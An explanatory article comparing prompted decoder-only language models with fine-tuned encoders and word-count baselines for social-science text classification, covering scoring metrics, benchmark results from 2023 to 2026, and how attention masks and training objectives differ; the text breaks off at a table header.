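# Decoder-only language models as text classifiers: where encoders and simple baselines do better, and how to test them

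## Three ways to assign a text to a category, and how they are scored

Text classification means sorting texts into predefined categories. For example, a mail filter separates junk from ordinary messages, and a political scientist labels parliamentary speeches by policy area. Programs have classified texts since the early 1960s. Most used hand-written rules until the late 1980s, after which programs increasingly learned from examples. Social scientists now also use chat models such as ChatGPT, which take an instruction in plain language and write a label.

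On many tasks, a much smaller language model trained on labelled examples is still more accurate than a large decoder-only model, and sometimes a program that only counts words is too. This was the general rule in 2023, but it no longer is. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science*, Ibrahim and Zaki (2026) compared the best current model, given only an instruction, with published scores for a small trained model. The best current model scored higher on 8 of 17 tasks and lower on 9. The result of such a comparison depends a good deal on what each system had to learn from and which score is used.

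Social scientists call the written rules for assigning categories a codebook. The Comparative Agendas Project, which tracks the issues that governments take up, has a codebook with 21 policy topics, from education to health care. Human annotators apply the codebook to a set of texts, and the label that a test then treats as correct is called the gold label. Gold labels are judgements, and experts can disagree about them. Sebastiani's *Machine Learning in Automated Text Categorization* gives the example of a news article about Bill Clinton attending the funeral of the jazz trumpeter Dizzy Gillespie, which one expert might file under politics, another under jazz, and a third under both. A good codebook makes such judgements repeatable.

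### Why social scientists label text in bulk

Labeling documents by category gives researchers a variable they can analyze. For example, if every tweet by a member of parliament has a topic label, a researcher can count topics by party and month and use the counts in a regression. Six million tweets are too many for people to read, so the usual solution was supervised classification, in which people label a sample and a program learns from it to label the rest.

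Ziems, Held and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Can Large Language Models Transform Computational Social Science?* that reliable supervised methods need a lot of labelled data, so the available data limited which theories researchers could test. Unsupervised methods avoid the expense of labelling, but they can group texts in ways that nobody can interpret.

Hand-labelling a small sample costs little. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* (2024) estimates that 1,000 texts take 12.5 hours and cost about $187, assuming 45 seconds per text and $15 an hour. But Sebők, Kovács and colleagues (2025) trained the classifiers in *Beyond Token Limits* on 150,661 hand-coded texts. At 45 seconds each, these would take almost 1,900 hours to label, and many were far longer than a tweet. A new codebook means paying for labelling again.

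Zero-shot labelling, in which a model gets an instruction but no labelled examples of the task, seemed to remove the need for most of this. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023), in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*, reported that ChatGPT was more accurate than online crowd workers by about 25 percentage points on average, on 6,183 tweets and news articles. Each label cost less than $0.003, about a thirtieth of the crowd workers' price. By 2026 some researchers took the accuracy as established. *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026) proposes asking how to get the most out of such models instead of whether they are useful annotators. However, its results varied with the prompt, the task and the model, and it recommends a new validation for every application.

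Someone still has to produce gold labels to check the output against, and the researcher pays for every text the model labels. *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation* estimated that labeling 6.2 million tweets with GPT-4 would cost $8,990 at 2024 prices, while having it label 1,000 tweets and training a conventional classifier on those would cost less than $15. Prices per word have since fallen, but Ibrahim and Zaki still estimate that labeling several million items with the leading models of September 2026 would cost five to six figures.

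### One tweet, three systems

In an invented example, a codebook asks for a tweet author's stance on tax cuts: "favour", "against" or "neither". The tweet is "Cut taxes, not nurses", and its gold label is "favour".

The oldest of the three systems is a linear classifier on word counts. It represents the tweet as a bag of words, a list of which terms occur and how often. TF-IDF weighting then raises the terms that are frequent in this text and rare elsewhere. In the version that Sebastiani gives as standard, the weight of term *t* in text *d* is

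tfidf(*t*, *d*) = (count of *t* in *d*) × log(*N* / *N*ₜ)

where *N* is the number of training texts and *N*ₜ the number of them that contain *t*. Suppose the researcher has 3,000 labelled tweets, of which 1,500 contain "taxes" and 30 contain "nurses". With natural logarithms "taxes" gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69, and "nurses" gets log 100, or 4.6. So far this measures only rarity. Training supplies the rest: for each label *k* the program learns one coefficient per term, adds up coefficient times weight into a score *s*ₖ, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function,

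*p*ₖ = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ).

This system learns only from the 3,000 labelled tweets, so a word that appears in none of them has no coefficient and is ignored. The system also ignores word order, so "Cut nurses, not taxes" has the same representation as the original and must receive the same label. Counting pairs of neighbouring words ("cut taxes") would distinguish the two, although Sebastiani found that experiments with phrases up to then had produced mixed results.

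An encoder is a language model in which every token (a word or a piece of one) can attend to the tokens on both sides of it, meaning that the numbers representing one token draw on the numbers representing others. The standard example is BERT (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018), and RoBERTa is a well-known descendant. Google pretrained BERT on about 3.3 billion words of books and Wikipedia, mainly by having it fill in masked words, so it has already learned from a lot of text before it is trained on labelled tweets.

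To classify, the program places a special marker in front of the tweet and takes the vector *C* that the model computes for that marker. A classification head, a small matrix *W* with one row per label, turns the vector into probabilities:

*p* = softmax(*C W*ᵀ).

In the smaller BERT, the vector has 768 entries, so three labels require 3 × 768 = 2,304 new numbers on top of the 110 million existing ones. Training on the labelled tweets then adjusts all of them together. This step is necessary because the new matrix initially contains no information about tax cuts, and Devlin and colleagues note in a footnote that *C* is not a meaningful representation of the sentence before fine-tuning. The model does take word order into account, so it can give the reversed tweet a different label.

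A decoder-only model is a language model in which each token attends only to itself and to earlier tokens, and which learns in pretraining to predict the next one. GPT, Claude and Llama are of this kind. Here the researcher writes a prompt with the codebook's rules, the tweet and a request for one of the three labels, and the model continues the text. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, explain the step to social scientists as an enlarged logistic regression:

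P(next token = *t*ᵢ) = exp(**w**ᵢᵀ**h**) / Σⱼ exp(**w**ⱼᵀ**h**)

where **h** is the vector the model has computed from the prompt and **w**ᵢ holds the learned weights of token *t*ᵢ.

The decoder-only model also uses a softmax, but it chooses among all the tokens in its vocabulary, while the linear classifier and the encoder choose among three labels. Nobody has fitted its weights to this task either. It may write "favour", "The author supports tax cuts", or a paragraph of reasoning, and a further step, the readout, must turn that output into one of the permitted labels. Ibrahim and Zaki point out that when the readout fails, it produces a wrong label rather than an error message.

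The systems also differ in how they use a category's name. Sebastiani's survey assumes that categories are mere symbols whose meaning is unavailable to the classifier. A researcher could rename "favour" to "class 2" and retrain the word-count model or the encoder without changing the result. The prompted model's only description of the task is the category names and the codebook's wording. If a research team uses "populist" in its own sense, the trained models can learn that sense from thousands of labelled examples, but the team has to spell it out for the prompted model.

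### Untrained against trained

The vocabulary for these differences goes back to the paper on GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, arranged the methods by how much data about the task each one uses:

- Fine-tuning updates the model's weights on labelled examples of the task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands of them.
- Few-shot classification puts a handful of labelled examples into the prompt and leaves the weights alone. For GPT-3 the number was usually 10 to 100, because no more would fit. With a single example the method is one-shot.
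- Zero-shot classification gives the model an instruction and nothing else.

The "zero" in "zero-shot" refers only to the number of examples in the prompt, not to what the model saw in pretraining. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognises one it has already seen.

None of these methods is limited to one architecture. OpenAI fine-tuned its first GPT, a decoder-only model, for each task, as people do with BERT. In social science, though, researchers nearly always fine-tune encoders and prompt decoder-only models. *Navigating the Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation* (2025) describes the debate as a choice between fine-tuning a transformer (the type of network behind all these models) and prompting a tool like ChatGPT with no examples or a few. When Sebők and colleagues compared encoders trained on 150,661 labelled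 texts with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which were given one example or none, the best encoder did better than the GPT models on the 21 policy topics. Ibrahim and Zaki likewise compare zero-shot models with a RoBERTa model that Ziems and colleagues had fine-tuned.

Comparing a prompted decoder with a trained encoder is useful to a researcher deciding how to spend a budget, since those are the available options. But it is weak evidence about architecture, because the encoder may have won only by having 150,661 labelled examples when the decoder had one. Measuring how much the direction of attention contributes requires training both kinds of model on the same labels.

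### The scores

All the usual scores start from a table of predictions against gold labels. For a class *i*, let *correct*ᵢ be the number of texts that belong to *i* and receive label *i*, *predicted*ᵢ the number that receive label *i*, and *actual*ᵢ the number whose gold label is *i*. With *N* texts and *n* classes:

- accuracy = Σᵢ *correct*ᵢ / *N*
- precision *P*ᵢ = *correct*ᵢ / *predicted*ᵢ
- recall *R*ᵢ = *correct*ᵢ / *actual*ᵢ
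- F1ᵢ = 2*P*ᵢ*R*ᵢ / (*P*ᵢ + *R*ᵢ) = 2 *correct*ᵢ / (*predicted*ᵢ + *actual*ᵢ)
- macro-F1 = (1/*n*) Σᵢ F1ᵢ
- Cohen's kappa = (accuracy − *chance*) / (1 − *chance*), where *chance* = Σᵢ (*predicted*ᵢ / *N*) × (*actual*ᵢ / *N*)

Precision is the share of texts assigned to a category that belong to it, and recall is the share of texts belonging to the category that were assigned to it. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either one is low. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all classes, giving each class equal weight regardless of its size. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what would be expected if each assigned labels at random, at their own label frequencies.

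In a hypothetical set of 1,000 posts, 100 are hateful. The simplest classifier labels every post "not hateful". This is called the majority-class baseline, and any serious model should beat it. A second model correctly flags 80 of the hateful posts but also wrongly flags 90 posts that are not hateful.

| | Always "not hateful" | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 0 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
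| False alarms | 0 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| F1, hateful | 0 | 0.59 |
| F1, not hateful | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.53 |

The model gets 80 + 810 = 890 posts right and the constant answer gets 900, so the constant answer has the higher accuracy. For the hateful class, the model has a precision of 80/170 and a recall of 80/100, which gives an F1 of 160/270, or 0.59. The constant answer has an F1 of zero for that class, and the model's macro-F1 is far higher. The model's kappa is also higher. It flags 170 of the 1,000 posts, so chance agreement is 0.17 × 0.10 + 0.83 × 0.90 = 0.764, and kappa is (0.89 − 0.764) / (1 − 0.764) = 0.53. The constant answer's accuracy equals its chance agreement, so its kappa is zero.

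Sebastiani calls this baseline the trivial rejector and warns that tuning a classifier for accuracy on a rare category may produce something very similar. Fang and colleagues therefore reserve accuracy for balanced data and suggest reporting kappa together with precision and recall for each class.

The choice of metric also changes rankings in real contests. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) re-scored a 2017 competition in which 37 systems labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral. The organisers ranked systems by recall averaged over the three classes, and two systems tied for first at 68.1%. The fifth-place system had the highest accuracy, 66.4%, and its recall was much more even across the classes. One of the winners had a recall of 88% on one class and 51% on another.

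The macro-F1 that a classifier can get without reading the text depends on the number of classes. With two classes of equal size, always giving the same label scores 0.33 and random guessing scores 0.50. With three, the scores are 0.17 and 0.33. In Ibrahim and Zaki's table, the fine-tuned RoBERTa scores 33.3 out of 100 on a two-class task about persuasion in conversations, where random guessing gets 50.0. This matches the score for always giving the same label, so training had probably collapsed and the encoder was doing just that. Outscoring it on this task is therefore weak evidence that a chat model is a good classifier.

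Some researchers use a second formula for macro F1, averaging precision and recall over the classes and then taking the harmonic mean of the two averages. In the hate-speech example this gives 0.78 instead of 0.76, but Opitz cites a proof that the two versions can differ by as much as 0.5. Of 42 contest reports he checked, fewer than a quarter included a formula. "Weighted F1", which Sebők and colleagues use, instead weights each class by its size, so the common classes dominate and the score behaves much like accuracy.

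Most of these scores depend on how common each class is in the test set. Fang and colleagues advise researchers to balance their gold-labelled texts across categories, because 100 random posts might contain hardly any hateful ones. Suppose the same model, with its recall of 0.8 on hateful posts and 0.9 on the others, is tested on a set that is half hateful. Macro-F1 rises from 0.76 to 0.85 and kappa from 0.53 to 0.70, although the model has not improved. Only the recalls stay the same, which is why Opitz recommends reporting recall for each class. With two classes, a reader can then work out the precision to expect in any corpus of similar texts. If one post in a hundred is hateful, recalls of 0.8 and 0.9 mean that about 7 of every 100 flagged posts are hateful.

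## How large the gap is, from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Ziems and colleagues tested zero-shot models on a set of tasks and fine-tuned an encoder for almost all of them. In September 2026, Ibrahim and Zaki tested 19 newer models zero-shot on most of the same texts. On the median task, the encoder's lead over the best zero-shot model fell from about ten points of macro-F1 to about two, on a scale of 0 to 100. Results vary widely by task. On one task, every prompted model still scores below chance, and on three others the best prompted model leads a working encoder by more than 20 points.

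### The 2023 benchmark

Ziems and colleagues chose 20 English classification tasks from across the social sciences. Ten concern single utterances, six concern conversations and four concern whole documents. Some ask for everyday judgements, such as the emotion in a tweet. Others are less familiar:

- Power: do a Wikipedia editor's comments suggest that the editor is an administrator?
- Semantic change: do two tweets use the same word in the same sense?
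- Discourse acts: is a Reddit comment a question, an answer, a disagreement or one of four other things?
- Empathy: does a reply to a distressed person on a support site ask specific questions about that person's situation, general questions, or none?

Each test set has at most 500 texts. The team tested 13 models on them, including OpenAI's GPT-3 series, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several sizes of FLAN. FLAN is an open family of encoder-decoder models with extra training in following instructions.

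For each task, the team member who knew it best wrote a prompt, and GPT-3.5 paraphrased it four times. The published score is the average over all five versions. In the prompts, the team listed the labels as lettered options and instructed the model to pick one even if it was uncertain. The team set the temperature to zero so that the model would choose its most probable output and, where the software allowed it, raised the probability of the permitted letters. A program then compared the output with the expected letter.

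The encoder was RoBERTa-large, with 355 million parameters. Ziems and colleagues tried 64 combinations of four learning rates, four batch sizes and four training lengths, and chose among them by F1 on separate validation data. They averaged the results over three random seeds. They described these baselines as a guide to how useful prompted models are in practice, and said they were not a fair comparison of methods.

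The best zero-shot model beat RoBERTa on only five of the 19 tasks with a published RoBERTa score, and on one of those, discourse acts, it led by a single point. Where it trailed, the gap ranged from 0.8 points on emotion to more than 40 on extracting the participants in an event. On figurative language, RoBERTa scored 99.2 and the best zero-shot model 62.3. The team read the errors that models shared on that task and found similes labelled as metaphors, although the words "like" and "as" usually mark a simile. They thought RoBERTa had probably learned those keywords.

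Putting a few labelled examples in the prompt did not reliably help. With three examples, the largest FLAN model's score rose from 34.7 to 41.5 on empathy but fell from 77.4 to 53.7 on misinformation. Ziems and colleagues tried this only with FLAN and did not adapt the prompts further.

### Four political tasks in 2024

A year later, Bucher and Martini (2024) reported a far larger gap in *Fine-Tuned 'Small' LLMs (Still) Significantly Outperform Zero-Shot Generative AI Models*. They fine-tuned five small models with default settings: two sizes of RoBERTa, DeBERTa, ELECTRA, and XLNet, which is similar in size but pretrained differently. They compared these with zero-shot GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and with a baseline that always predicts the most common class.

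| Task | Commonest class | Best fine-tuned model | Best chat model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone of *New York Times* articles on the US economy | 42 | 90 | 84 |
| Stance of tweets on Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the Supreme Court | 33 | 93 | 57 |
| Anger in German political texts | 42 | 85 | 18 |
| Nationalist parties' positions on the EU | 30 | 82 | 26 |

The scores are macro-F1. On two of the four tasks, predicting the same label for every text scored higher than every chat model. Bucher and Martini concluded that zero-shot classification is decent for standard tasks like sentiment but does not generalise well to specialised ones, which probably appear less often in the models' training data.

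The prompts in Bucher and Martini's appendix suggest that a scoring error explains much of this gap. On the anger task, which had two possible labels, the chat models chose the right one for only 15 to 20% of the texts. Random guessing would get 50%, and calling every text angry would get 29%. Unreadable answers cannot be the cause, because Bucher and Martini repeated each query until the model returned a valid label. A classifier that is wrong this consistently must be detecting the difference between angry texts and the rest. Reversing its answers would make it right 80 to 85% of the time, compared with 87 to 89% for the fine-tuned models. The two label codes were most likely swapped somewhere in the scoring, in which case most of the 67-point gap is an error.

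The EU task has a different problem, which is that the prompt did not match the human coders' categories. The coders' middle category, which held 83% of the texts, was for criticism of EU policies and demands for reform. The prompt instead asked about support for leaving the EU and offered the labels "neutral", "pro-Leave" and "very pro-Leave". The coders would put a party's call to reform farm subsidies in the middle category, while a model that follows the prompt would reasonably label it "neutral". On the Kavanaugh task, the prompt asked for the stance towards "the given text" and never mentioned Kavanaugh. The encoders learned the task from the labels, so they did not need a prompt that described it.

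The newspaper task is therefore the only one of the four where the chat models were clearly given the right question and the scoring looks sound. The encoder led there by six points of macro-F1 and five points of accuracy (92% against 87%). Bucher and Martini scored the fine-tuned models on only 200 texts, which by itself gives a margin of error of about four points either way. The ± figures in their tables are much smaller because they reflect only the variation between three training runs. So the encoder was probably better at this task, but only by a few points.

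The paper's results on training data are more reliable because they do not depend on the prompts. Bucher and Martini retrained RoBERTa-large on samples of 50 to 1,000 labelled texts. Macro-F1 rose quickly at first and began to level off between 200 and 500 texts. Labelling 500 texts at 45 seconds each takes one person a little over six hours. Accuracy was misleading in these tests. On the EU task, it was high even with very few labels because the poorly trained model always chose the most common class.

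### The September 2026 re-run

Ibrahim and Zaki mainly studied decision models, a new kind of product that takes a question with a fixed list of answers and returns one of them, along with a probability for each answer. They tested Jev, the first commercial decision model, from TypeSafe. To judge its accuracy, they also ran 19 ordinary language models, whose results matter most here.

Ibrahim and Zaki used 18 of the 20 tasks, with the same test texts and gold labels, for a total of 7,977 items. The models included commercial ones from OpenAI (GPT-5.6), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), and open ones such as Llama, DeepSeek and OpenAI's GPT-OSS. Each model received the 2023 prompts word for word, with one added line asking for its confidence. For RoBERTa and GPT-4, they copied the 2023 scores rather than retraining RoBERTa or rerunning GPT-4.

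The two dropped tasks both involve extracting events from documents and do not fit a multiple-choice format. RoBERTa led on them by 23 and 42 points in 2023, so leaving them out makes prompted models look somewhat better overall.

The table gives macro-F1 for the 17 tasks with a published RoBERTa score. The last column is the best 2026 score minus RoBERTa's.

| Task (number of labels) | Chance | Fine-tuned RoBERTa | Best zero-shot, 2023 | Best zero-shot, 2026 | Difference |
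|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy (3) | 33.3 | 71.6 | 35.9 | 31.4 | −40.2 |
| Emotion (6) | 16.7 | 71.6 | 70.8 | 61.9 | −9.7 |
| Politeness (3) | 33.3 | 75.8 | 59.7 | 67.8 | −8.0 |
| Figurative language (4) | 25.0 | 99.2 | 62.3 | 92.5 | −6.7 |
| Humour (2) | 49.5 | 73.1 | 61.3 | 69.3 | −3.8 |
| Implicit hate (6) | 16.7 | 62.5 | 32.3 | 59.7 | −2.8 |
| Ideology of news articles (3) | 33.3 | 85.1 | 51.5 | 82.6 | −2.5 |
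| Power (2) | 49.5 | 72.7 | 56.9 | 71.1 | −1.6 |
| Toxicity later in a conversation (2) | 50.0 | 64.6 | 55.4 | 63.0 | −1.6 |
| Ideology of sentences (3) | 33.3 | 64.8 | 60.0 | 65.3 | +0.5 |
| Misinformation (2) | 50.0 | 81.6 | 77.4 | 83.9 | +2.3 |
| Persuasion strategy (7) | 14.3 | 52.0 | 56.4 | 72.4 | +20.4 |
| Discourse acts (7) | 14.3 | 49.6 | 50.6 | 71.1 | +21.5 |
| Semantic change (2) | 50.0 | 62.3 | 56.9 | 84.9 | +22.6 |
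| Stance (3) | 33.3 | 36.1 | 76.0 | 75.8 | +39.7 |
| Conversational persuasion (2) | 50.0 | 33.3 | 53.9 | 75.0 | +41.7 |
| Dialect features (23) | 3.3 | 3.0 | 32.9 | 59.8 | +56.8 |

Some of the biggest improvements since 2023 are on tasks that had looked hardest. For classifying news articles by ideology, the best score for a prompted model has risen from 51.5 to 82.6, within three points of the encoder. Ziems and colleagues had suspected that long and complex inputs were the main obstacle, since no prompted model they tested did well on whole documents.

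Models have not improved at classifying empathy. The 19 models had macro-F1 scores between 20.6 and 31.4, all below the 33.3 that random guessing gets. The best model classified 39% of the replies correctly, slightly more than chance, so its low macro-F1 must come from doing badly on at least one of the three labels. A later section discusses why prompting works poorly for these labels.

On emotion, the best language model score fell by about nine points, from FLAN's 70.8 in 2023 to 61.9 in 2026. Poor gold labels complicate any comparison. Ziems and colleagues examined 50 tweets that every model had misclassified and judged that at least 18 had the wrong gold label. Ibrahim and Zaki also tested small open decision models, two of which scored 76.6 and 81.0 on emotion, above RoBERTa. Ibrahim and Zaki could not rule out that the models they tested had seen the public datasets in training.

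### Testing the comparison from both sides

In three of the prompted models' eight wins, the encoder had apparently learned nothing. RoBERTa scored slightly below chance on dialect features and less than three points above chance on stance. On conversational persuasion, it probably gave every text the same label. Its score there is an average over three seeds, so this probably happened in all three runs.

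RoBERTa may have failed on stance because of a mismatch between its training data and the test. The dataset covers six topics, but the test used only tweets about Donald Trump. If RoBERTa learned mainly from tweets about the other topics, such as abortion and atheism, it had little chance of recognising support for Trump. A prompted model needs no such examples, which helps a researcher who has a new topic and no labels. But the result is not evidence that prompting beats an encoder trained on data about the topic being tested.

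Without these three tasks, the encoder leads on 9 of the remaining 14. Its median lead across the 14 is two points, compared with 10.5 points in 2023. The 2023 figure includes FLAN, which is not a decoder-only model. With only OpenAI's models included, the 2023 median lead was about 16 points. By either measure, most of the gap on the typical task has closed.

With 500 test texts and an accuracy of around 70%, the margin of error is about four points either way. Seven of the 14 differences fall within it, from humour at −3.8 to misinformation at +2.3. Ibrahim and Zaki computed confidence intervals for Jev against each language model, but not for the language models against RoBERTa. A cautious count is four clear wins for the encoder (empathy, emotion, politeness and figurative language), three for the prompted models (persuasion strategy, discourse acts and semantic change), and seven tasks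 too close to call.

The three clear wins for prompting could partly reflect weak encoders. Ziems and colleagues reported that their RoBERTa matched or beat the best earlier results on ten tasks, including semantic change and persuasion strategy. Their list is less reassuring because it also includes conversational persuasion.

A second bias comes from how the best model was chosen. Ibrahim and Zaki picked the winner separately for each task, using the scores on the test texts themselves. A researcher with a new task cannot do this, and the highest of 19 noisy scores tends to be a lucky one. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had the highest median score of the 19 models, beats RoBERTa on 7 of the 17 tasks, compared with 8 for the per-task winners. Using one model throughout therefore hardly changes the count, but it has a larger effect on the margins. On the 14 tasks with a working encoder, Gemini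 3.8 Flash trails by a median of about four points, twice the shortfall of the per-task winners. On the power task, it is 6.4 points behind, while the best model is 1.6 behind.

Choosing a weaker model lowers scores much more. Llama 4 Scout, one of the cheapest in the test, beats RoBERTa on only the three tasks with failed encoders. Among the strongest models, however, price is a poor guide to performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash cost $0.86 per 1,000 texts, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $7.90 and had a lower median score.

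Other features of the test favour the prompted models too. RoBERTa dates from 2019, and better encoders exist. In Bucher and Martini's EU task, for example, DeBERTa scored ten points higher than RoBERTa-large, although the two were within a point on the other three tasks. All the test sets are public and older than the 2026 models, so the answers may be in some models' training data. Ibrahim and Zaki also left unreadable answers out of the scores instead of counting them as errors. This makes little difference for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had 34 such answers in 7,977, but more for Claude Fable 5.1, which had 312.

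Other features of the comparison put the new models at a disadvantage. The prompts were written for the models of 2023 and never adapted to the new ones. Ibrahim and Zaki ran the OpenAI and Gemini models at a low reasoning setting, and gave none of the models any labelled examples. The added line about confidence changed accuracy by a median of only 0.2 points on the three tasks where they checked, but by as much as 11.4 points for one model on implicit hate. A researcher who tuned the prompt on validation data, as Ziems and colleagues tuned RoBERTa, might well get better results. It is hard to tell which set of biases is larger, and either could reverse a median difference of two points.

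The results also apply only to models available on 20 September 2026, when Ibrahim and Zaki ran the main tests.

### Why GPT-4 is a poor yardstick

Ibrahim and Zaki also compared 2026 models with GPT-4's 2023 scores. The best 2026 model scores higher on 16 of the 18 tasks, but GPT-4 was a weak baseline, scoring below chance on seven of them: figurative language, implicit hate, misinformation, semantic change, empathy, conversational persuasion and power. On implicit hate, GPT-4 scored 3.7, while random guessing among the six labels would score 16.7.

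Ziems and colleagues do not explain these scores in their discussion of the results, but the scores suggest a fault in the readout. On misinformation, GPT-4 got 26.9, while the older GPT-3.5 got 55.0 and all 19 models in 2026 got at least 78.7 with essentially the same prompt. With two equally common labels, always giving the same answer scores 33.3. To score lower, a model must be wrong more often than right or give answers that the program cannot match to a label. Ziems and colleagues noticed in early trials that models hedged, refused to discuss offensive texts, or invented their own labels. If GPT-4 still did this in the final runs, simple string-matching would have counted those answers as errors. The tables may also contain mistakes, since GPT-4's score on power is 42.0 in one and 59.7 in another.

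The best 2023 zero-shot score from any model is therefore a better comparison than GPT-4's score. The 2026 models beat it on 14 of 18 tasks. The exceptions are empathy, emotion, stance (lower by 0.2 points) and character tropes, where the model reads a film character's lines and picks one of 114 types, such as the absent-minded professor. On tropes, GPT-4 scored 44.9 and the best 2026 model scored 26.2. But the published chance level for this task is 36.9, while random guessing among 114 types would score about 1, so at least part of that row is wrong.

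### Can the type of task predict the gap?

Ibrahim and Zaki looked for a pattern that would predict which tasks suit a prompted model, but only for Jev, their decision model. Jev scored lower than the best language model on 14 of the 15 tasks in their main analysis, by a median of 11.6 points, at a median of one forty-fourth of the price. They then checked whether five features of a task could explain the size of this deficit.

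Across the 15 tasks, the size of the deficit did not correlate significantly with any of four task properties. The rank correlation was 0.41 with the number of labels, −0.36 with how evenly the labels were distributed, −0.44 with text length and 0.01 with RoBERTa's score on the task. The deficit was also similar for utterances, conversations and documents. With only 15 tasks, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.5 to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate effect of text length or the number of labels.

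This analysis compares two prompted systems. Ibrahim and Zaki did not test whether the same features predict the encoder's lead over the language models. The two gaps may have different causes, because RoBERTa has learned from labelled examples, while Jev and the language models work from the category names and a description.

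## What the direction of attention and the training objective contribute

In the 2023 and 2026 comparisons, the encoders had been trained on labelled examples and the chat models had not, so those scores cannot show whether encoders are better classifiers by design. The direction of attention and the pretraining objective could both matter. In 2025, two groups trained encoders and decoders on the same text, then fine-tuned them on the same labels. The encoders usually scored higher, typically by two to five points.

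### What each word's vector can contain

Suppose a researcher wants to classify the author's stance in the remark "Great plan, said nobody". The first two words are praise, but the last word turns them into criticism.

A language model represents each token as a vector and revises that vector in every layer. Attention is the step that moves information between positions. Each position *i* produces a query **q**ᵢ, a key **k**ᵢ and a value **v**ᵢ from its current vector, and then collects a weighted sum of values:

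outputᵢ = Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ **v**ⱼ, where *a*ᵢⱼ = exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ⱼ/√*d* + *m*ᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(**q**ᵢ·**k**ₗ/√*d* + *m*ᵢₗ)

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors and *m* is the mask. An encoder uses bidirectional attention, in which every entry of the mask is zero, so every position can draw on every other. A decoder-only model uses causal attention, in which *m*ᵢⱼ is minus infinity whenever *j* comes after *i*, so the weight *a*ᵢⱼ is exactly zero. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* (2023) shows the causal mask as a matrix with zeros on and below the diagonal and minus infinity above it.

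| Position | Causal attention can draw on | Bidirectional attention can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Great | all four words |
| plan | Great, plan | all four words |
| said | Great, plan, said | all four words |
| nobody | all four words | all four words |

In every layer of a model with causal attention, the vector for "Great" would be identical if the remark ended in "said everybody". An encoder can mix "nobody" into the vector for "Great" in the first layer, so later layers work with the corrected vector. The causal model can still get the answer right because its last position draws on the whole remark, but it has to do all the reinterpreting there, using vectors for "Great" and "plan" that were computed without "nobody".

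The mask also determines where a classifier can read off the class. BERT uses a marker placed before the text, which works because the marker attends to everything after it. In a causal model, a marker at the front would attend only to itself, so a classifier reading it would give every text the same label. Decoder-only classifiers therefore usually read the last position. *VRLLM* (2026), a method for classifying table rows written out as text, treats the label as the token that follows the row and predicts it from the row's last position. The order of a prompt matters for the same reason. If the codebook comes after the tweet, the model computes the tweet's vectors without information about the categories.

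Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, argue informally that bidirectional attention suits tasks where the evidence is scattered, because a causal model has to carry information from left to right and cannot go back. Their test gives this mixed support. They fine-tuned several models on logic puzzles that ask whether a conclusion follows from a list of facts and rules. On puzzles in ordinary words, the decoder-only Qwen3-1.7B got 73% right and the far smaller BERT-base got 71%. When random character strings replaced the words, Qwen fell to 53%, close to guessing, and BERT fell to 61%. GPT-5 scored 100% on both versions without fine-tuning. It writes out intermediate steps before answering, and every token it writes can attend to the whole puzzle, so a causal model that reasons in text can do something like rereading the puzzle.

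A more direct way to measure the causal mask's effect is to remove it. Two papers did this for tasks that label each word, such as finding names. Causal attention should hurt most on these tasks because an early word's label has to come from that word's own vector, which has no information about later words. *Label Supervised LLaMA Finetuning* found that vectors computed with the causal mask did significantly worse on such tasks. *Looking Right is Sometimes Right* (2024) reports that removing the mask from some layers made large decoders competitive with the best systems but did not help small ones. There is less reason to expect a large effect when classifying whole texts, because the last position can already attend to the entire text.

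### The two training losses

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, write out both objectives. For a text of tokens *x*₁ to *x*_T, the next-token loss is

L(next) = −Σₜ log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁)

and the masked-token loss is

L(masked) = −Σ_{i∈M} log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*_M)

where *M* is a random set of positions and *x*_M is the text with those positions blanked out. Both losses are low when the model gives high probability to the words that were really there. For "Great plan, said nobody", next-token training asks the model to predict "plan" from "Great", then "said" from "Great plan", and so on. Masked training might show it "Great ___, said nobody" and ask only for the missing word, which the model can infer from both sides.

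A model learns more from each text in next-token training than in masked training because it predicts every token. Masked training usually hides only about 15% of the tokens, according to *Improving Transfer Learning for Sequence Labeling Tasks* (2025), so a text of 100 tokens supplies about 15 predictions. According to the same thesis, masking happens only in pretraining, which creates a mismatch with the complete texts that the model later classifies.

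The direction of attention and the training objective normally go together. Next-token training needs a causal mask because, with bidirectional attention, the model could copy the next token from the input. Researchers can separate the two only after pretraining, by changing the mask.

### Matched pairs from 17 million to 1 billion parameters

Earlier comparisons of encoders and decoders used models that differed in size, data and training recipe. In *Seq vs Seq*, Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025) removed these differences by training the Ettin models, pairs of encoders and decoders in six sizes. The two models in a pair have the same number and width of layers and the same training data, and differ only in attention and training objective. They trained most pairs on about 2 trillion tokens, and the largest on a third of that because they ran short of computing time.

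The classification test was MNLI, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The table gives accuracy after fine-tuning. The last column is for decoders given extra masked training before fine-tuning, a step discussed later in this section.

| Parameters | Encoder | Decoder | Encoder's lead | Decoder after extra masked training |
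|---|---|---|---|---|
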